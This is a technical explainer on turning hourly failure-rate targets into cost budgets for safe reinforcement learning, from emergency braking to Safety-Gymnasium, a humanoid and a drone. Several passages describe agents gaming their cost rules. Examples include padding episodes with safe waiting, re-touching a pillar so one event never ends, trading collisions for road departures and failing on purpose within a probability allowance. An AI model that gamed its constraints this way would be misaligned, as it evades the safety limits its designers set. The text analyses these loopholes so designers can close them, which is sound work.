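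Myers and Saigol (2020), in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, use the same division to decide whether a vehicle passes a set of simulated tests. They divide the tolerable hourly rate by how often the scenario occurs to get the acceptable share of failed runs. In their example, that share is 10⁻⁷, and a vehicle exactly at the limit has a 37% chance of completing 10 million runs without a failure. Completing that many runs without a failure therefore would not show that a vehicle meets the limit.

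Their hourly limit applies to each type of scenario separately. If the target covers the whole braking function, the different types of demand have to share it:

r₁p₁ + r₂p₂ + … ≤ λ.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out once every 10 hours and a car ahead brakes sharply once every 2 hours. If each hazard gets half of the 10⁻⁷ per hour, the budgets are 5 × 10⁻⁷ per pedestrian and 10⁻⁷ per braking car.

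Any error in the demand rate causes a proportionate error in the budget. The table shows what happens if the designer assumes one demand in 10 hours and trains a policy that exactly meets the resulting budget of 10⁻⁶.

| True demand rate | Actual failures per hour | Correct budget per demand |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 20 hours | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Once in 10 hours | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Once in 5 hours | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
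| Once an hour | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ |

The rate may also have been right at first but changed later. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, a British report on preventing tank overflows, warns that the number of fillings a year can change for commercial reasons without anyone noticing that the safety analysis depended on it. A car that switches from motorway commuting to city deliveries poses the same problem.

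The demand rate and the simulator must also use the same definition of a demand. If the rate counts every obstacle but the simulator presents only the hardest tenth, each episode represents 100 hours of driving and has a budget of 10⁻⁵, assuming the policy never fails on the easier obstacles. Researchers also can't assume that a conversion factor measured for one policy holds for another. *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares two systems that override a driving policy to prevent collisions. In accelerated tests, which concentrate on dangerous situations, the benchmark system had 8.2 collisions per 1,000 km and the new system had 6.0. In naturalistic driving, the rates were 4.1 and 2.4 per million km. The accelerated tests therefore raised the collision rate by a factor of 2,000 for the benchmark system and 2,500 for the new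 one, perhaps because the two fail in different situations.

In some simulated demands, no policy can prevent a collision. *Autonomous Braking and Throttle System* (2020) includes episodes that begin at such a high speed, 100 km/h, that the vehicle crashes even if it brakes fully from the first moment. If one episode in a thousand is like this, no policy can get its failure probability below 10⁻³, so a budget of 10⁻⁶ is impossible to meet and the penalty weight would keep rising throughout training. The designer can leave these episodes out of the policy's budget, but if such situations also occur on real roads, the resulting crashes still count towards the vehicle's hourly failure rate and have to be reduced by other means, such as a lower approach speed.

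When a collision is unavoidable, a cost based on severity makes more sense than a count of collisions. Porav and Newman (2019), in *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision*, trained policies for situations where a collision was imminent. The policy whose penalty depended on the likely injuries did better than the one with a fixed penalty for any collision. But a budget in units of injury needs a target in the same units, which a PFH doesn't provide.

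### Time at risk

Danger sometimes comes as a stretch of time, such as following a lorry closely, and it is then easier to estimate what fraction of driving time is dangerous than to count demands. Call this fraction q. If failures do harm only during that time, the hourly rate over all driving is q times the rate inside it. The rate inside may therefore be λ/q, and an episode of duration T spent wholly in danger gets the budget

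λT/q.

For q = 0.001, the permitted rate in danger is 10⁻⁴ per hour, and a 10-second episode gets 2.8 × 10⁻⁷.

This is lower than 10⁻⁶ per demand because the two examples assume different amounts of dangerous time. The fraction q equals the demand rate times the average duration of a demand in hours. If there is one demand every 10 hours and q is 0.001, each demand lasts 36 seconds on average. A 36-second episode would have a budget of 10⁻⁶, and a 10-second episode has 10/36 of that because it covers only part of the demand.

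*MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) uses the same weighting to work out how often a car's perception system may make an error. It multiplies the share of driving time in each speed range by the chance of a potentially dangerous situation at that speed and adds the results. For a lead vehicle that accelerates, the chances are 0.1%, 0.3% and 0.4% in three speed ranges that make up 23%, 64% and 13% of driving time. This gives a q of about 0.0027, so for this situation alone the error rate could be about 375 times the target rate for the vehicle.

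Dividing by both r and q would count the same fact twice. The fuel storage report makes the same point about human errors, where a frequency calculated as the number of times a year someone does a task, multiplied by the chance of a mistake each time, already includes the time at risk. In the braking example, dividing 10⁻⁶ by 0.001 again would permit one failure in a thousand demands, which is 1,000 times too lax.

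The factor q is also wrong for latent faults. According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), engineers may use a time-at-risk factor only for failures that are detected immediately, or if they can reliably find hidden failures before the dangerous period begins. Suppose a radar fails silently at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. If nobody notices, it will still be broken when the next obstacle appears, so nearly every failure leads to a missed demand and the dangerous failure rate is close to 10⁻⁵ per hour. Multiplying by q = 0.001 would wrongly give 10⁻⁸ per hour.

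### Diluting danger with safe time

Adding safe time to an episode raises its budget, and adding too much causes the opposite error. If 990 seconds of empty road precede the 10-second episode, its duration becomes 1,000 seconds and the budget λT rises a hundredfold, from 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 2.8 × 10⁻⁸, although the car faces the same obstacle. If real driving has one obstacle every 10 hours, that budget is still 36 times too strict. With 100 hours of empty road per obstacle, the budget would be 10⁻⁵, ten times too lax. λT is right only if the episode also contains one obstacle per 10 hours. If the designer has already divided λ by q, even a little added safe time makes the budget too lax, because λ/q applies only to time in danger.

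A failure rate measured over short episodes can overstate the rate over longer runs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles* (2024) trains a robot arm to dodge obstacles in episodes of at most 2 seconds. In each of two environments, the trained agent completes 91% of episodes without a collision, which converts to 170 collisions an hour if the rate is constant. When the robot kept running from starts where it had survived the first 2 seconds, the mean time to a collision was 85 seconds in one environment and over 40,000 seconds in the other, or 42 and fewer than 0.1 collisions an hour. Only the second environment has a region that no moving obstacle reaches, where the robot can retreat.

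That policy is meant to retreat, but retreating becomes a loophole when the agent has a job to do and the designer limits the average cost per step. An agent that is 100 times over the limit in 10-second episodes can meet it by waiting somewhere safe for 990 seconds before each obstacle, without braking any better. A reward for finishing quickly discourages this only if waiting loses the agent more reward than careless driving gains it. Averaging over only the dangerous steps is better, but the agent could then lower its average by creeping towards the pedestrian and spending longer in danger.

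A budget per demand removes both incentives. But it does not limit how many demands the agent creates, and a policy that controls the car's speed and distance can create many. If the policy follows other cars more closely and demands double, the hourly failure rate doubles even though p stays at 10⁻⁶. According to the IEC guidance on Omron's site, multiplying demand rate by failure probability is similarly valid only if the protection system is adequately independent of whatever causes the demands. When one policy both drives and brakes, the designer has to measure the demand rate again after each round of training.

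### Exposure by duration or frequency

The standard ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), includes both versions of the calculation in a coarser form. It rates each hazardous event by the severity of the possible injury, how easily people can avoid it, and exposure. Exposure is how likely the vehicle is to be in a situation where the fault matters, with five classes from E0 to E4.

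The consultancy Kugler Maag explains that engineers can rate exposure by duration or by frequency. They use duration, which corresponds to q, when a fault has an immediate effect. For headlights that go out on a dark road, they estimate the share of operating time spent driving at night. They use frequency, which corresponds to r, when a fault shows only in a certain situation, as when an airbag fails to inflate in a collision. The choice follows the same logic as AIChE's rule about hidden faults, since a broken airbag will still be broken when a crash happens.

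An exposure class is too coarse to put into λ/r or λ/q. *A Scenario-Based Approach to Assess Exposure for ASIL Determination* also argues that the standard's example tables can lead to ratings that are too high or too low, because the tables treat operational situations one at a time, although an accident may require several at once.

Emergency braking needs both kinds of exposure. Failing to brake matters only when there is an obstacle, so its exposure is measured by how frequently obstacles appear. Braking hard for no reason has an immediate effect, and its danger depends on how much of the time another car is close behind. Episodes that all start with an obstacle cannot measure this second failure, so a policy that brakes hard at everything could score perfectly on them. The two override systems in the 2020 comparison had fairly similar collision rates in the accelerated tests, but the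 benchmark braked hard 95.5 times per 1,000 km and the new system 3.9 times.

Unwanted braking therefore needs its own budget and its own episodes of ordinary driving. If another car is close behind 10% of the time, and the target for this hazard is also 10⁻⁷ per hour, the policy can brake hard without cause at most 10⁻⁶ times per hour of ordinary driving. Here the right budget per episode is the rate times the duration, because the episode contains ordinary driving.

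## Safety-Gymnasium: what a budget of 25 cost steps says about violations

A collision ends a braking episode, so the program can record it only once. In Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robot tasks for safe reinforcement learning, the robot carries on after a violation, and the program records a cost at every step the robot spends in an unsafe state. Researchers usually allow an average of 25 such steps per 1,000-step episode. This limits the average time in unsafe states to 2.5%, but a policy that just meets the budget may have a violation in every episode or in only one out of forty.

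### Where the limit of 25 comes from

The tasks come from Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes three robots: a point that turns and moves, a wheeled car and a four-legged walker. The robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box to targets, one after another. The obstacles are circular hazard zones on the floor, fragile vases, solid pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. Each episode has a new random layout.

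By default, a step has a cost of 1 if the robot does anything unsafe during it and 0 otherwise. *engine.py*, the file that builds the tasks, assigns a dwell cost to every step in which the robot is in a hazard zone or touches a vase or pillar.

The environments come without a cost limit. Ray and colleagues regard the limit as the designer's choice, and in their experiments they set d = 25 for every constrained algorithm, with episodes of 1,000 steps. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt and extended the benchmark and kept the limit of 25 for all the constrained algorithms it compared. It also added tasks in which a walking or running robot has a speed limit and incurs a cost of 1 for every step above it.

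Some researchers use other limits. For the speed-limit tasks, *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) gives a limit of 5 per 1,000 steps in its main text but 25 in its appendix. For navigation, the limit is 10 per 400-step episode.

To convert any of these limits to an hourly rate, we need the physical length of a step. The Safety Gym code runs 10 physics steps for each control step, and its physics simulator, MuJoCo, has a default physics step of 2 milliseconds. At that setting the agent acts 50 times a second, an episode lasts 20 seconds, and 25 cost steps last half a second. A robot's model file can set a different physics step, so the step and episode durations in this section apply only to the default. The share of unsafe time doesn't depend on this setting, so a limit of 25 cost steps in 1,000 allows 90 seconds of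 unsafe time per hour.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *Safety Gym*, described constrained training as choosing an acceptable collision rate in advance and adjusting the penalty until the agent meets it. Converting a budget of 90 seconds per hour into a collision rate requires knowing how long a collision lasts. Ray and colleagues argue that equal sums of cost typically mean equal risk. That is plausible if harm builds up with exposure, as with heat or radiation, but less plausible for a collision, where most of the harm may come from the first contact.

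### Bounds on the violation probability

Let C be the total cost of an episode of N steps, where each step costs 0 or 1. C is zero in an episode without a violation, and between 1 and N in an episode with one. Averaging over all episodes gives δ ≤ E[C] ≤ Nδ, where E[C] is the mean cost, and therefore

E[C]/N ≤ δ ≤ min(1, E[C]).

With a mean of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode, the violation probability δ can be anything from 2.5% to 100%. It is 2.5% if one episode in forty is unsafe at every step and the rest have no unsafe steps, and 100% if every episode has exactly 25 unsafe steps.

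Published comparisons therefore give little information about how many episodes include a violation. On PointGoal1, the easier goal task for the point robot with hazards present, Ji and colleagues measured a mean cost of 22.9 for the TRPO-Lagrangian algorithm, which they marked as within the limit of 25, and 27.4 for CPO, which they marked as over it. By the formula, δ, the share of episodes with a violation, is at least 2.3% for TRPO-Lagrangian's policy and at least 2.7% for CPO's. Either could be 100%, so CPO's policy may well have fewer episodes with a violation.

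The lower bound is informative when the mean cost is very high. Ji and colleagues also trained a four-legged robot without a constraint, and it broke the speed limit in an average of 944 of 1,000 steps, so at least 94% of its episodes contained a violation. The upper bound is informative only when the mean cost is below 1.

### When one event lasts many steps

Getting from a mean cost to a probability requires the average length of a violation. Suppose separate dangerous events start at random at a constant rate, with an average of μ per episode, and each lasts m steps on average. The expected cost is then μm, so μ = E[C]/m. An episode has no events with probability exp(−μ), which gives

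δ = 1 − exp(−E[C]/m).

This is the constant-rate formula with E[C]/m in place of λT. The table applies it to policies that all have a mean cost of 25.

| Average length of an event | At 50 steps per second | Events per episode | Violation probability | Events per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 0.1 seconds | 5 | 99% | 900 |
| 25 steps | 0.5 seconds | 1 | 63% | 180 |
| 100 steps | 2 seconds | 0.25 | 22% | 45 |
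| 250 steps | 5 seconds | 0.1 | 9.5% | 18 |

The benchmark would score these policies as equally safe, although the first has 50 times as many events per hour as the last.

A designer who starts from an hourly target λ can set the cost budget to d = λTm. For a target of 10⁻⁷ events per hour, 20-second episodes and events that each last 25 steps, d is 1.4 × 10⁻⁸. The usual limit of 25 is 1.8 billion times higher. That limit is useful for comparing algorithms but has no connection to the rates in the SIL table.

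A budget set by d = λTm can become wrong during training because m depends on the policy. Suppose the designer measures m = 25 cost steps per event early on and sets d = 25 to allow one event per episode. If the agent then learns to leave hazard zones after 5 steps, it can enter five of them per episode and still meet the budget. The shorter events may be an improvement, but there are five times as many as the target allows. The designer therefore has to keep measuring m during training, as with the demand rate.

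Speed also affects m. The default hazard zone has a radius of 0.3 metres. A robot that drives straight across it at 1 metre per second is inside for 0.6 seconds and collects a cost of 30, which is more than the whole budget. At 2 metres per second, the same crossing costs 15. The lower cost is right if the zone represents a patch of toxic ground, but wrong if it represents a place where people walk, because the faster robot is more dangerous there.

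The formula also assumes that every episode has the same event rate, which is unlikely with random layouts. If half the layouts contain no danger on the robot's route and the other half produce two events on average, the mean cost with m = 25 is still 25, and the formula still gives 63%. The true violation probability is 43%, because the events are concentrated in half of the episodes. The formula therefore overestimates the probability, as it does for flights of varying length. It also underestimates it slightly, because a new event cannot start while another is in progress, so the rate during safe time has to be about 2.5% higher than E[C]/m implies.

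### How unevenly cost is spread in practice

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured how cost varies between episodes. They evaluated five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks for the point robot, covering nine of the fifteen possible combinations, with one to four training runs for each. After training, they ran each policy for 100 episodes, with a new layout every time. For each run they recorded the mean cost and the average cost of the ten worst episodes. (The second figure is an estimate of the conditional value at risk, a common measure in finance.)

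Across the nine combinations of algorithm and task, the mean cost of the worst tenth of episodes ranged from 110 to 455, or 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget of 25. The highest figure comes from a single training run, whose policy earned almost no reward. Only CPO on PointGoal1 met the budget on average, with a mean cost of 19, though its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139.

So most of these policies exceeded the budget on average as well as in the tail. On PointGoal1, three of the algorithms earned returns of 25.4 to 25.7 at mean costs of 47 to 52. Ji and colleagues had measured a return of 26.3 and a cost of 48.2 on the same task for an algorithm with no constraint. The constraint may therefore have had little effect on those three, so they are weak evidence about policies that meet a mean budget.

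Tetteh and Fleming illustrate the problem with an invented policy that has no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10 and its violation probability is 10%. Treating the mean as a count of independent events gives a probability of 1 − exp(−10), or 99.995%. If each bad episode contains one long violation, the cluster formula with m = 100 gives 9.5%, which is close to the true 10%.

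Their two statistics also allow a better lower bound on δ than E[C]/N. Let W be the average cost of the worst tenth. Every other episode costs no more than the cheapest episode in the worst tenth, and so no more than W. The other episodes contribute E[C] − 0.1W to the mean, so at least a fraction (E[C] − 0.1W)/W of all episodes must be costly ones from outside the worst tenth. Adding the worst tenth itself gives

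δ ≥ E[C]/W,

provided that some of the cost falls outside the worst tenth. The table applies this to five of the nine combinations. The results are approximate where Tetteh and Fleming averaged over several runs.

| Algorithm and task | Training runs | Mean cost | Worst tenth | Lowest possible violation probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian, PointGoal1 | 3 | 47 | 110 | 43% |
| FOCOPS, PointButton1 | 3 | 86 | 246 | 35% |
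| PPO-Lagrangian, PointGoal1 | 4 | 55 | 229 | 24% |
| CPO, PointGoal1 | 3 | 19 | 139 | 14% |
| SAC-Lagrangian, PointGoal2 | 1 | 51 | 455 | 11% |

A single step can cost more than 1 in these navigation tasks because the program adds up the different types of violation. The bound still holds, but the simpler bound E[C]/N needs a correction. If a step can cost up to 2, for example, the lower limit halves.

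Tetteh and Fleming call a policy tail-safe if its worst tenth of episodes averages no more than 25 unsafe steps. This is a sensible criterion if long exposure is the danger, but it does not limit the violation probability. A policy with exactly 25 unsafe steps in every episode is tail-safe, yet every episode contains a violation. Improving the tail can even raise the minimum violation probability given by the new bound. If CPO's worst tenth fell from 139 to 25 while its mean stayed at 19, the minimum share of episodes with a violation would rise from 14% to 76%.

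In another of their results, nearly all the cost came from the worst tenth of episodes. Their own method had a mean cost of 20 on a box-pushing task, and the worst tenth averaged 204, which contributes about 20 to the mean. CPO's mean cost on PointGoal1 was almost the same, at 19, but the worst tenth accounted for only about three quarters of it.

Even a high total cost does not show whether the robot had one long violation or many short ones. Tetteh and Fleming plotted how cost built up during 40 episodes for one policy per task, and in the worst navigation episodes it rose through much of the episode. The robot could have been stuck in one hazard zone or could have kept going back.

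A separate policy was also trained on PointGoal1 for each of several numbers of hazard zones. With one, four, eight and sixteen zones, the worst tenth had average costs of 41, 82, 177 and 397. The result for two zones did not fit the pattern, and single training runs are noisy. Still, costs should rise in this way if each hazard zone is a demand. In that case, the cost depends on how crowded the floor is as well as how skilled the policy is.

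### Doubling the control frequency

If a robot stays in a hazard zone for half a second, it collects a cost of 25 at 50 steps per second and 50 at 100 steps per second. Its behaviour is the same, but it just meets a budget of 25 at the lower rate and reaches twice that budget at the higher one. A dwell cost is proportional to the step rate f, so its budget must be too. An event cost does not change, because the robot still enters the zone once.

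The navigation limit of 10 used by Li and colleagues is a real example of this scaling. They made the simulation time step 2.5 times longer than in the original tasks to speed up learning, so their 400 steps cover the same time as 1,000 original steps, and 10 cost steps cover the same time as 25 original ones. Both limits allow the robot to spend 2.5% of the episode in danger. If they had kept the limit at 25 for 400 steps, it could have spent 6.25% of the episode in danger. But if the cost had counted collisions instead, lowering the limit from 25 to 10 would have been a mistake, because it would have made the requirement 2.5 times stricter for the same 20 seconds.

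Dividing the budget by the number of steps gives the same permitted share of time in violation at any frequency, but only if episodes run to their full length. In several of the speed-limit tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls over. A robot that falls after 100 steps can spend 25 of them, a quarter of its time, above the limit and still meet the budget.

### Counting events instead of steps

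The simplest fix is to record cost in seconds by adding 1/f for each unsafe step, where f is the control frequency in hertz. At 50 Hz, the limit of 25 steps becomes 0.5 seconds, which stays valid at any other control frequency. This suits dangers that grow with exposure, but the violation probability is as uncertain as before, because an average of 0.5 seconds per episode can mean a short violation in every episode or an occasional long one.

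For a target in events per hour, the program can instead record a cost of 1 only when the robot was safe at the previous step and is unsafe now. The total is then the number of entries into an unsafe state, and the event-count budget d = λT applies directly. The program needs the previous state as well as the current one, which is easy if the cost function takes both.

Counting a cost only on entry has three drawbacks. Staying inside a hazard zone adds no further cost, so the cost doesn't train the robot to leave. A robot that wobbles on the edge of the zone can register a dozen entries in a second, although an observer would call that one event. The agent also gets fewer signals to learn from, since a half-second stay produces one cost step instead of 25. Li and colleagues found that with sparse costs, training algorithms underestimated future cost early on, and they consider this the main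 bottleneck in the navigation tasks. Their tasks still counted a cost for every step inside a hazard, so entry-only costs would probably make the problem worse.

Ending the episode at the first violation also removes the dwell cost. Li and colleagues did this in a driving simulator, where a collision, leaving the road or driving on the wrong side costs 10 and ends the episode. Because each violation costs at least 10, their limit of 0.01 corresponds to a violation probability of at most 0.001. In 2,000 test runs of their method at a junction without traffic lights, they counted 12 collisions and 2 departures from the road, a rate of 0.7%, or about seven times what the limit allows. When they let episodes continue after a violation, cars that had left the road often stayed there until the end and filled the training data with useless experience. But a robot that has to carry on after a bump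 can't practise what to do next if every bump ends the episode.

Requiring a minimum gap between events keeps the wobbling robot's single violation from being counted as several. Continuous glucose monitoring, in which a sensor under a diabetic patient's skin takes a reading every few minutes, uses such a gap. A low-glucose event begins once the readings have stayed below 70 mg/dL for 15 minutes and ends once they have been back at or above that level for 15 minutes, so a brief recovery doesn't split one event into two. Doctors set a separate target for the total time below 70 mg/dL, usually under 4% of the day for most adults, which is a dwell budget.

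For a robot, the designer would keep the minimum gap but drop the minimum duration, because a collision can do harm in a few milliseconds. In an example episode, a robot brushes a pillar three times, for 0.1 seconds each time and with 0.2 seconds between touches. Several seconds later, it leans on another pillar for 0.5 seconds. The table shows what each measure would record with a minimum gap of one second.

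| Measure | At 50 steps per second | At 100 steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe steps | 40 | 80 |
| Unsafe time | 0.8 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| Entries | 4 | 4 |
| Events at least one second apart | 2 | 2 |
| Longest unbroken run of unsafe steps | 25 | 50 |

The designer has to judge how long the gap should be. With a gap of 0.1 seconds, the same episode has four events, and with a gap of 10 seconds it may have only one. The designer has to use the same gap in training as in the data behind the hourly target. An agent can also exploit the rule by touching the pillar again every 0.9 seconds. The first event then never ends, and the agent can keep doing this for the whole episode at a cost of 1.

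The designer can close most of these loopholes by setting separate budgets for events and unsafe seconds. The event budget follows from the hourly target, and the time budget encourages the robot to leave a hazard zone and to stop touching the pillar. Separate budgets can also help when some violations are worse than others. Li and colleagues found that when collisions had a higher cost than leaving the road, the car learned to drive off the road instead of avoiding the collision. With a separate limit for each, it could not trade one for the other in this way.

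Published results would be more useful if they also included the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps. An episode with a total cost of 100 contains at least 20 separate runs if the longest is 5 steps, but exactly one if the longest is 100. This measure is awkward to use as a training constraint because it is a maximum, not a sum over steps, so the agent would need a counter in its state. It also depends on the control frequency unless researchers report it in seconds.

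Researchers can estimate the violation probability itself from the benchmark's existing records by counting the episodes with any cost, but a useful estimate takes many episodes. By the 3/p rule used for emergency braking, 100 test episodes without a violation show only that δ is below about 3%. For 20-second episodes, that still allows about five violations an hour.

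## A humanoid and a drone: the same target at 50 and 100 control steps per second

A limit on unsafe steps, such as the benchmark's 25, doesn't determine the probability of a violation. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) instead derive the cost limit from a target violation probability. They trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot with a target of a violation in at most 10% of episodes, and a Crazyflie, a small quadcopter drone, with a target of at most 5%. Episodes last 10 seconds for both robots. The humanoid's policy runs at 50 steps per second and the drone's at 100, so the number of steps per episode, N, is 500 for the humanoid and 1,000 for the drone.

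### The training method and its results

The method builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that repeatedly collects experience and changes the policy a little towards higher reward. Mestres and colleagues add a filter to each change. From the same experience, the program estimates V, the amount by which the policy exceeds its cost limit (negative if there is room to spare), and g, the direction in which V rises fastest as the policy's parameters change. A proposed change ξ passes if

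αV + g·ξ + (β/2)|ξ|² ≤ 0,

where α and β are positive constants. A policy within its limit may therefore become slightly more costly, and a policy over its limit has to become cheaper. If PPO's change fails the test, the program takes the nearest one that passes.

The humanoid learns to walk, squat and crawl. When walking, it has to keep its base at least 0.67 metres above the ground, avoid leaning too far, and keep its centre of pressure within the area its feet support. When squatting, its base has to stay above 0.4 metres, and when crawling, its base and head have to stay below 0.2 metres. The drone has to reach a hover target that changes every 5 seconds while staying at least 10 centimetres from the arena's edge and from obstacles, some of which fly towards it.

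In walking, the filtered policy had far fewer violations than plain PPO and eventually earned a similar reward. In squatting, it was safer than CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, two standard constrained algorithms, and earned more than CPO. PPO with a penalty for unsafe behaviour did about as well, but only with the right penalty weight, which varies by task. On the drone, PPO with penalties gained reward at the expense of safety, and larger penalties made training unstable. The filtered policies also worked on the real robots without further training.

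In theory, the filter ensures with high probability that a policy that starts within its limit will exceed it during training by no more than the estimation error allows. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not meet all the theory's conditions, including the required number of simulated runs. The evidence for safety in practice is therefore the violation rates they measured, which they publish as training curves.

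### The targets as hourly rates

With λ = −ln(1 − δ)/T, the humanoid's limit of 0.1 per 10-second episode corresponds to 38 violations per hour, and the drone's limit of 0.05 corresponds to 18.

These rates count violations, which are not necessarily accidents. The humanoid commits a violation when its base drops 13 centimetres below the 0.793 metres that the walking reward encourages, which can happen without a fall. The drone commits one when it comes within 10 centimetres of an obstacle, and its episode continues unless it makes contact. Converting the drone's target to a collision rate requires knowing the share of violations that end in contact. If that share is 1%, the target allows 0.18 collisions per hour. Staying below 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, the upper limit of SIL 1, would require fewer than one violation in 1.8 million to be dangerous.

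The rates also apply only to the training conditions. The drone has to avoid many more obstacles during an hour in an arena where they fly at it than during an hour in an empty warehouse.

### The per-step allowance

Mestres and colleagues limited the number of unsafe steps, setting the limit low enough to guarantee the required violation probability. Their theory also covers constraining that probability directly, but they found that doing so tended to stall learning, possibly because each episode gives only one safe-or-unsafe result.

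The guarantee comes from the union bound, which says that the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. Let pₖ be the chance that the agent is in an unsafe state at step k. Then

δ ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N.

The sum on the right is the expected number of unsafe steps, so this is the upper bound δ ≤ E[C] from the benchmark. It needs no assumption about independence. If the average of the pₖ is at most δ/N, the sum is at most δ, and so is the violation probability. The allowance per step is

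- 0.1/500 = 2 × 10⁻⁴ for the humanoid
- 0.05/1,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁵ for the drone.

Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) proved in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* that this allowance is sufficient. They call a policy (1 − δ)-safe if it stays in the safe set for the whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ. Such a policy is safe for at least a fraction 1 − δ of its steps on average, but the reverse is not true. A humanoid that is unsafe for one second in every 10-second episode is safe 90% of the time, yet its violation probability is 100%. Paternain and colleagues therefore raise the required fraction from 1 − δ to 1 − δ/N, which for the humanoid means from 90% to 99.98%.

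Mestres and colleagues apply the allowance by subtracting it from the cost at every step, so an unsafe step costs 1 − δ/N and a safe one costs −δ/N. The average total cost must not exceed zero. They list a cost limit of 0 for CPO. That limit allows an average of 0.1 unsafe steps per humanoid episode if the program has already subtracted the allowance, but none if it uses an ordinary cost of 1 per unsafe step.

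In practice, a safe step earns the full allowance only when the robot is far from the boundary of the safe set. The drone earns

(δ/N)(1 − exp(−h)),

where h is 6 times its predicted clearance in metres beyond the safety margin over the next half second, or 10 times its current clearance from the arena's edge beyond the margin if that is smaller. With h = 0.6, which corresponds to a predicted clearance of 10 centimetres beyond the margin, it earns 45% of the allowance. A drone that spent nearly all its time at that distance could have only 0.023 unsafe steps per episode on average, not 0.05. (These sums leave out discounting, which training used and which weakens the guarantee.)

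### How much stricter the allowance is than the target

A limit of 0.1 unsafe steps per 10-second episode allows an average of 2 milliseconds of unsafe time per episode at 50 Hz and 1 millisecond at 100 Hz. At 50 Hz, a single one-second violation uses up the allowance for 500 episodes.

The benchmark's cluster formula, δ = 1 − exp(−E[C]/m), converts the expected cost per episode, E[C], into a violation probability, where m is the average length of a violation in steps. The table assumes a typical violation lasts one second.

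| Requested violation probability | Control frequency | Steps per violation | Probability the limit allows | Violations per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (humanoid) | 50 Hz | 50 | 0.002 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 100 Hz | 100 | 0.001 | 0.36 |
| 0.05 (drone) | 100 Hz | 100 | 0.0005 | 0.18 |

The humanoid's designer asked for at most 38 violations per hour and would get a limit of 0.72. With a faster controller, the same request would give a limit of 0.36, even though the danger and the target are unchanged. The drone's limit is about 100 times stricter than the request. If every violation lasted only one step, the limit would match the target almost exactly.

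A policy that meets the step limit therefore also meets the probability target, but a policy can meet the target and still exceed the step limit. For example, Tetteh and Fleming's invented policy has a violation probability of exactly 0.1, the humanoid's target, but its mean cost of 10 is a hundred times the limit.

An overly strict limit might not matter if safe behaviour were free, but it can rule out policies that earn more reward. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, put an upper bound on the loss:

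lost reward ≤ κδ(N − 1)/N.

Here κ is the Lagrange multiplier of the step limit, which caps the share of unsafe steps at δ/N. It measures the reward gained per unit increase in that cap. Any policy with a violation probability of at most δ has an unsafe share of at most δ, because its violation-free episodes contain no unsafe steps. The best policy that meets the probability target therefore earns no more than the best policy with an unsafe share of at most δ. Raising the cap from δ/N to δ increases the reward by at most κδ(N − 1)/N, since the gains shrink as the cap rises. The proof assumes the policy can represent any behaviour, though Chen and colleagues say large neural networks add only a small error.

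For the humanoid, the cap would move by 0.0998. If an extra percentage point of unsafe time is worth 3 units of reward, κ is 300 and the loss is at most 30 units. But a small δ does not guarantee a small loss, because κ is usually unknown before training and tends to be high when the limit is hard to meet. In a navigation task, Chen and colleagues found that the bound shrank as they demanded more safety, but it showed no clear trend with a simpler type of policy and a different layout.

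A designer who knows that violations typically last m steps could instead set the limit at about δm, which is 5 unsafe steps for the humanoid if violations last one second. This recovers most of the lost freedom but gives up the guarantee, because violations may become shorter and more frequent during training. Counting only entries into an unsafe state keeps the guarantee at any control frequency without penalizing long violations more than short ones, provided that starting an episode in an unsafe state counts as an entry.

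### Constraining the probability directly

Chen and colleagues show how an algorithm can train on the violation probability itself. Their simpler version learns about safety only from episodes that are safe at every step, so an agent that nearly always fails gets almost no information. An improved version estimates the chance, after each action, of staying safe until the episode ends. It can then learn from the safe part of an episode that later fails.

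They compared both versions with a constraint on unsafe steps in a simulated moon landing, where the lander had to stay below a speed limit. The target was 95% safe episodes. The results below are averages over ten training runs.

| Method | Safe episodes |
|---|---|
| No constraint | 84.3% |
| Constraint on unsafe steps | 89.0% |
| Direct, simpler version | 93.3% |
| Direct, improved version | 95.3% |

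The improved version also earned nearly as much reward as the unconstrained agent. By the union bound, a policy that met the tightened limit of δ/N would be safe in at least 95% of episodes, so the 89.0% shows that at least some of those ten policies did not meet it. A step limit guarantees the target only if the trained policy meets the limit, which is hard when the limit is so low.

If the only limit is on the probability of failure, an agent allowed to fail in 10% of episodes can fail on purpose in that many when doing so saves effort. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) demonstrates this with controllers that minimise a task cost. In its simplest environment, a standard controller's unsafe runs had an average task cost of 0.96, compared with 16.38 for its safe runs. When the designers optimised only the safe runs, the average cost of the unsafe ones rose to 6.85, so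 failing no longer saved as much. A limit on unsafe steps discourages deliberate failure if the episode continues after a failure, because every further unsafe step counts.

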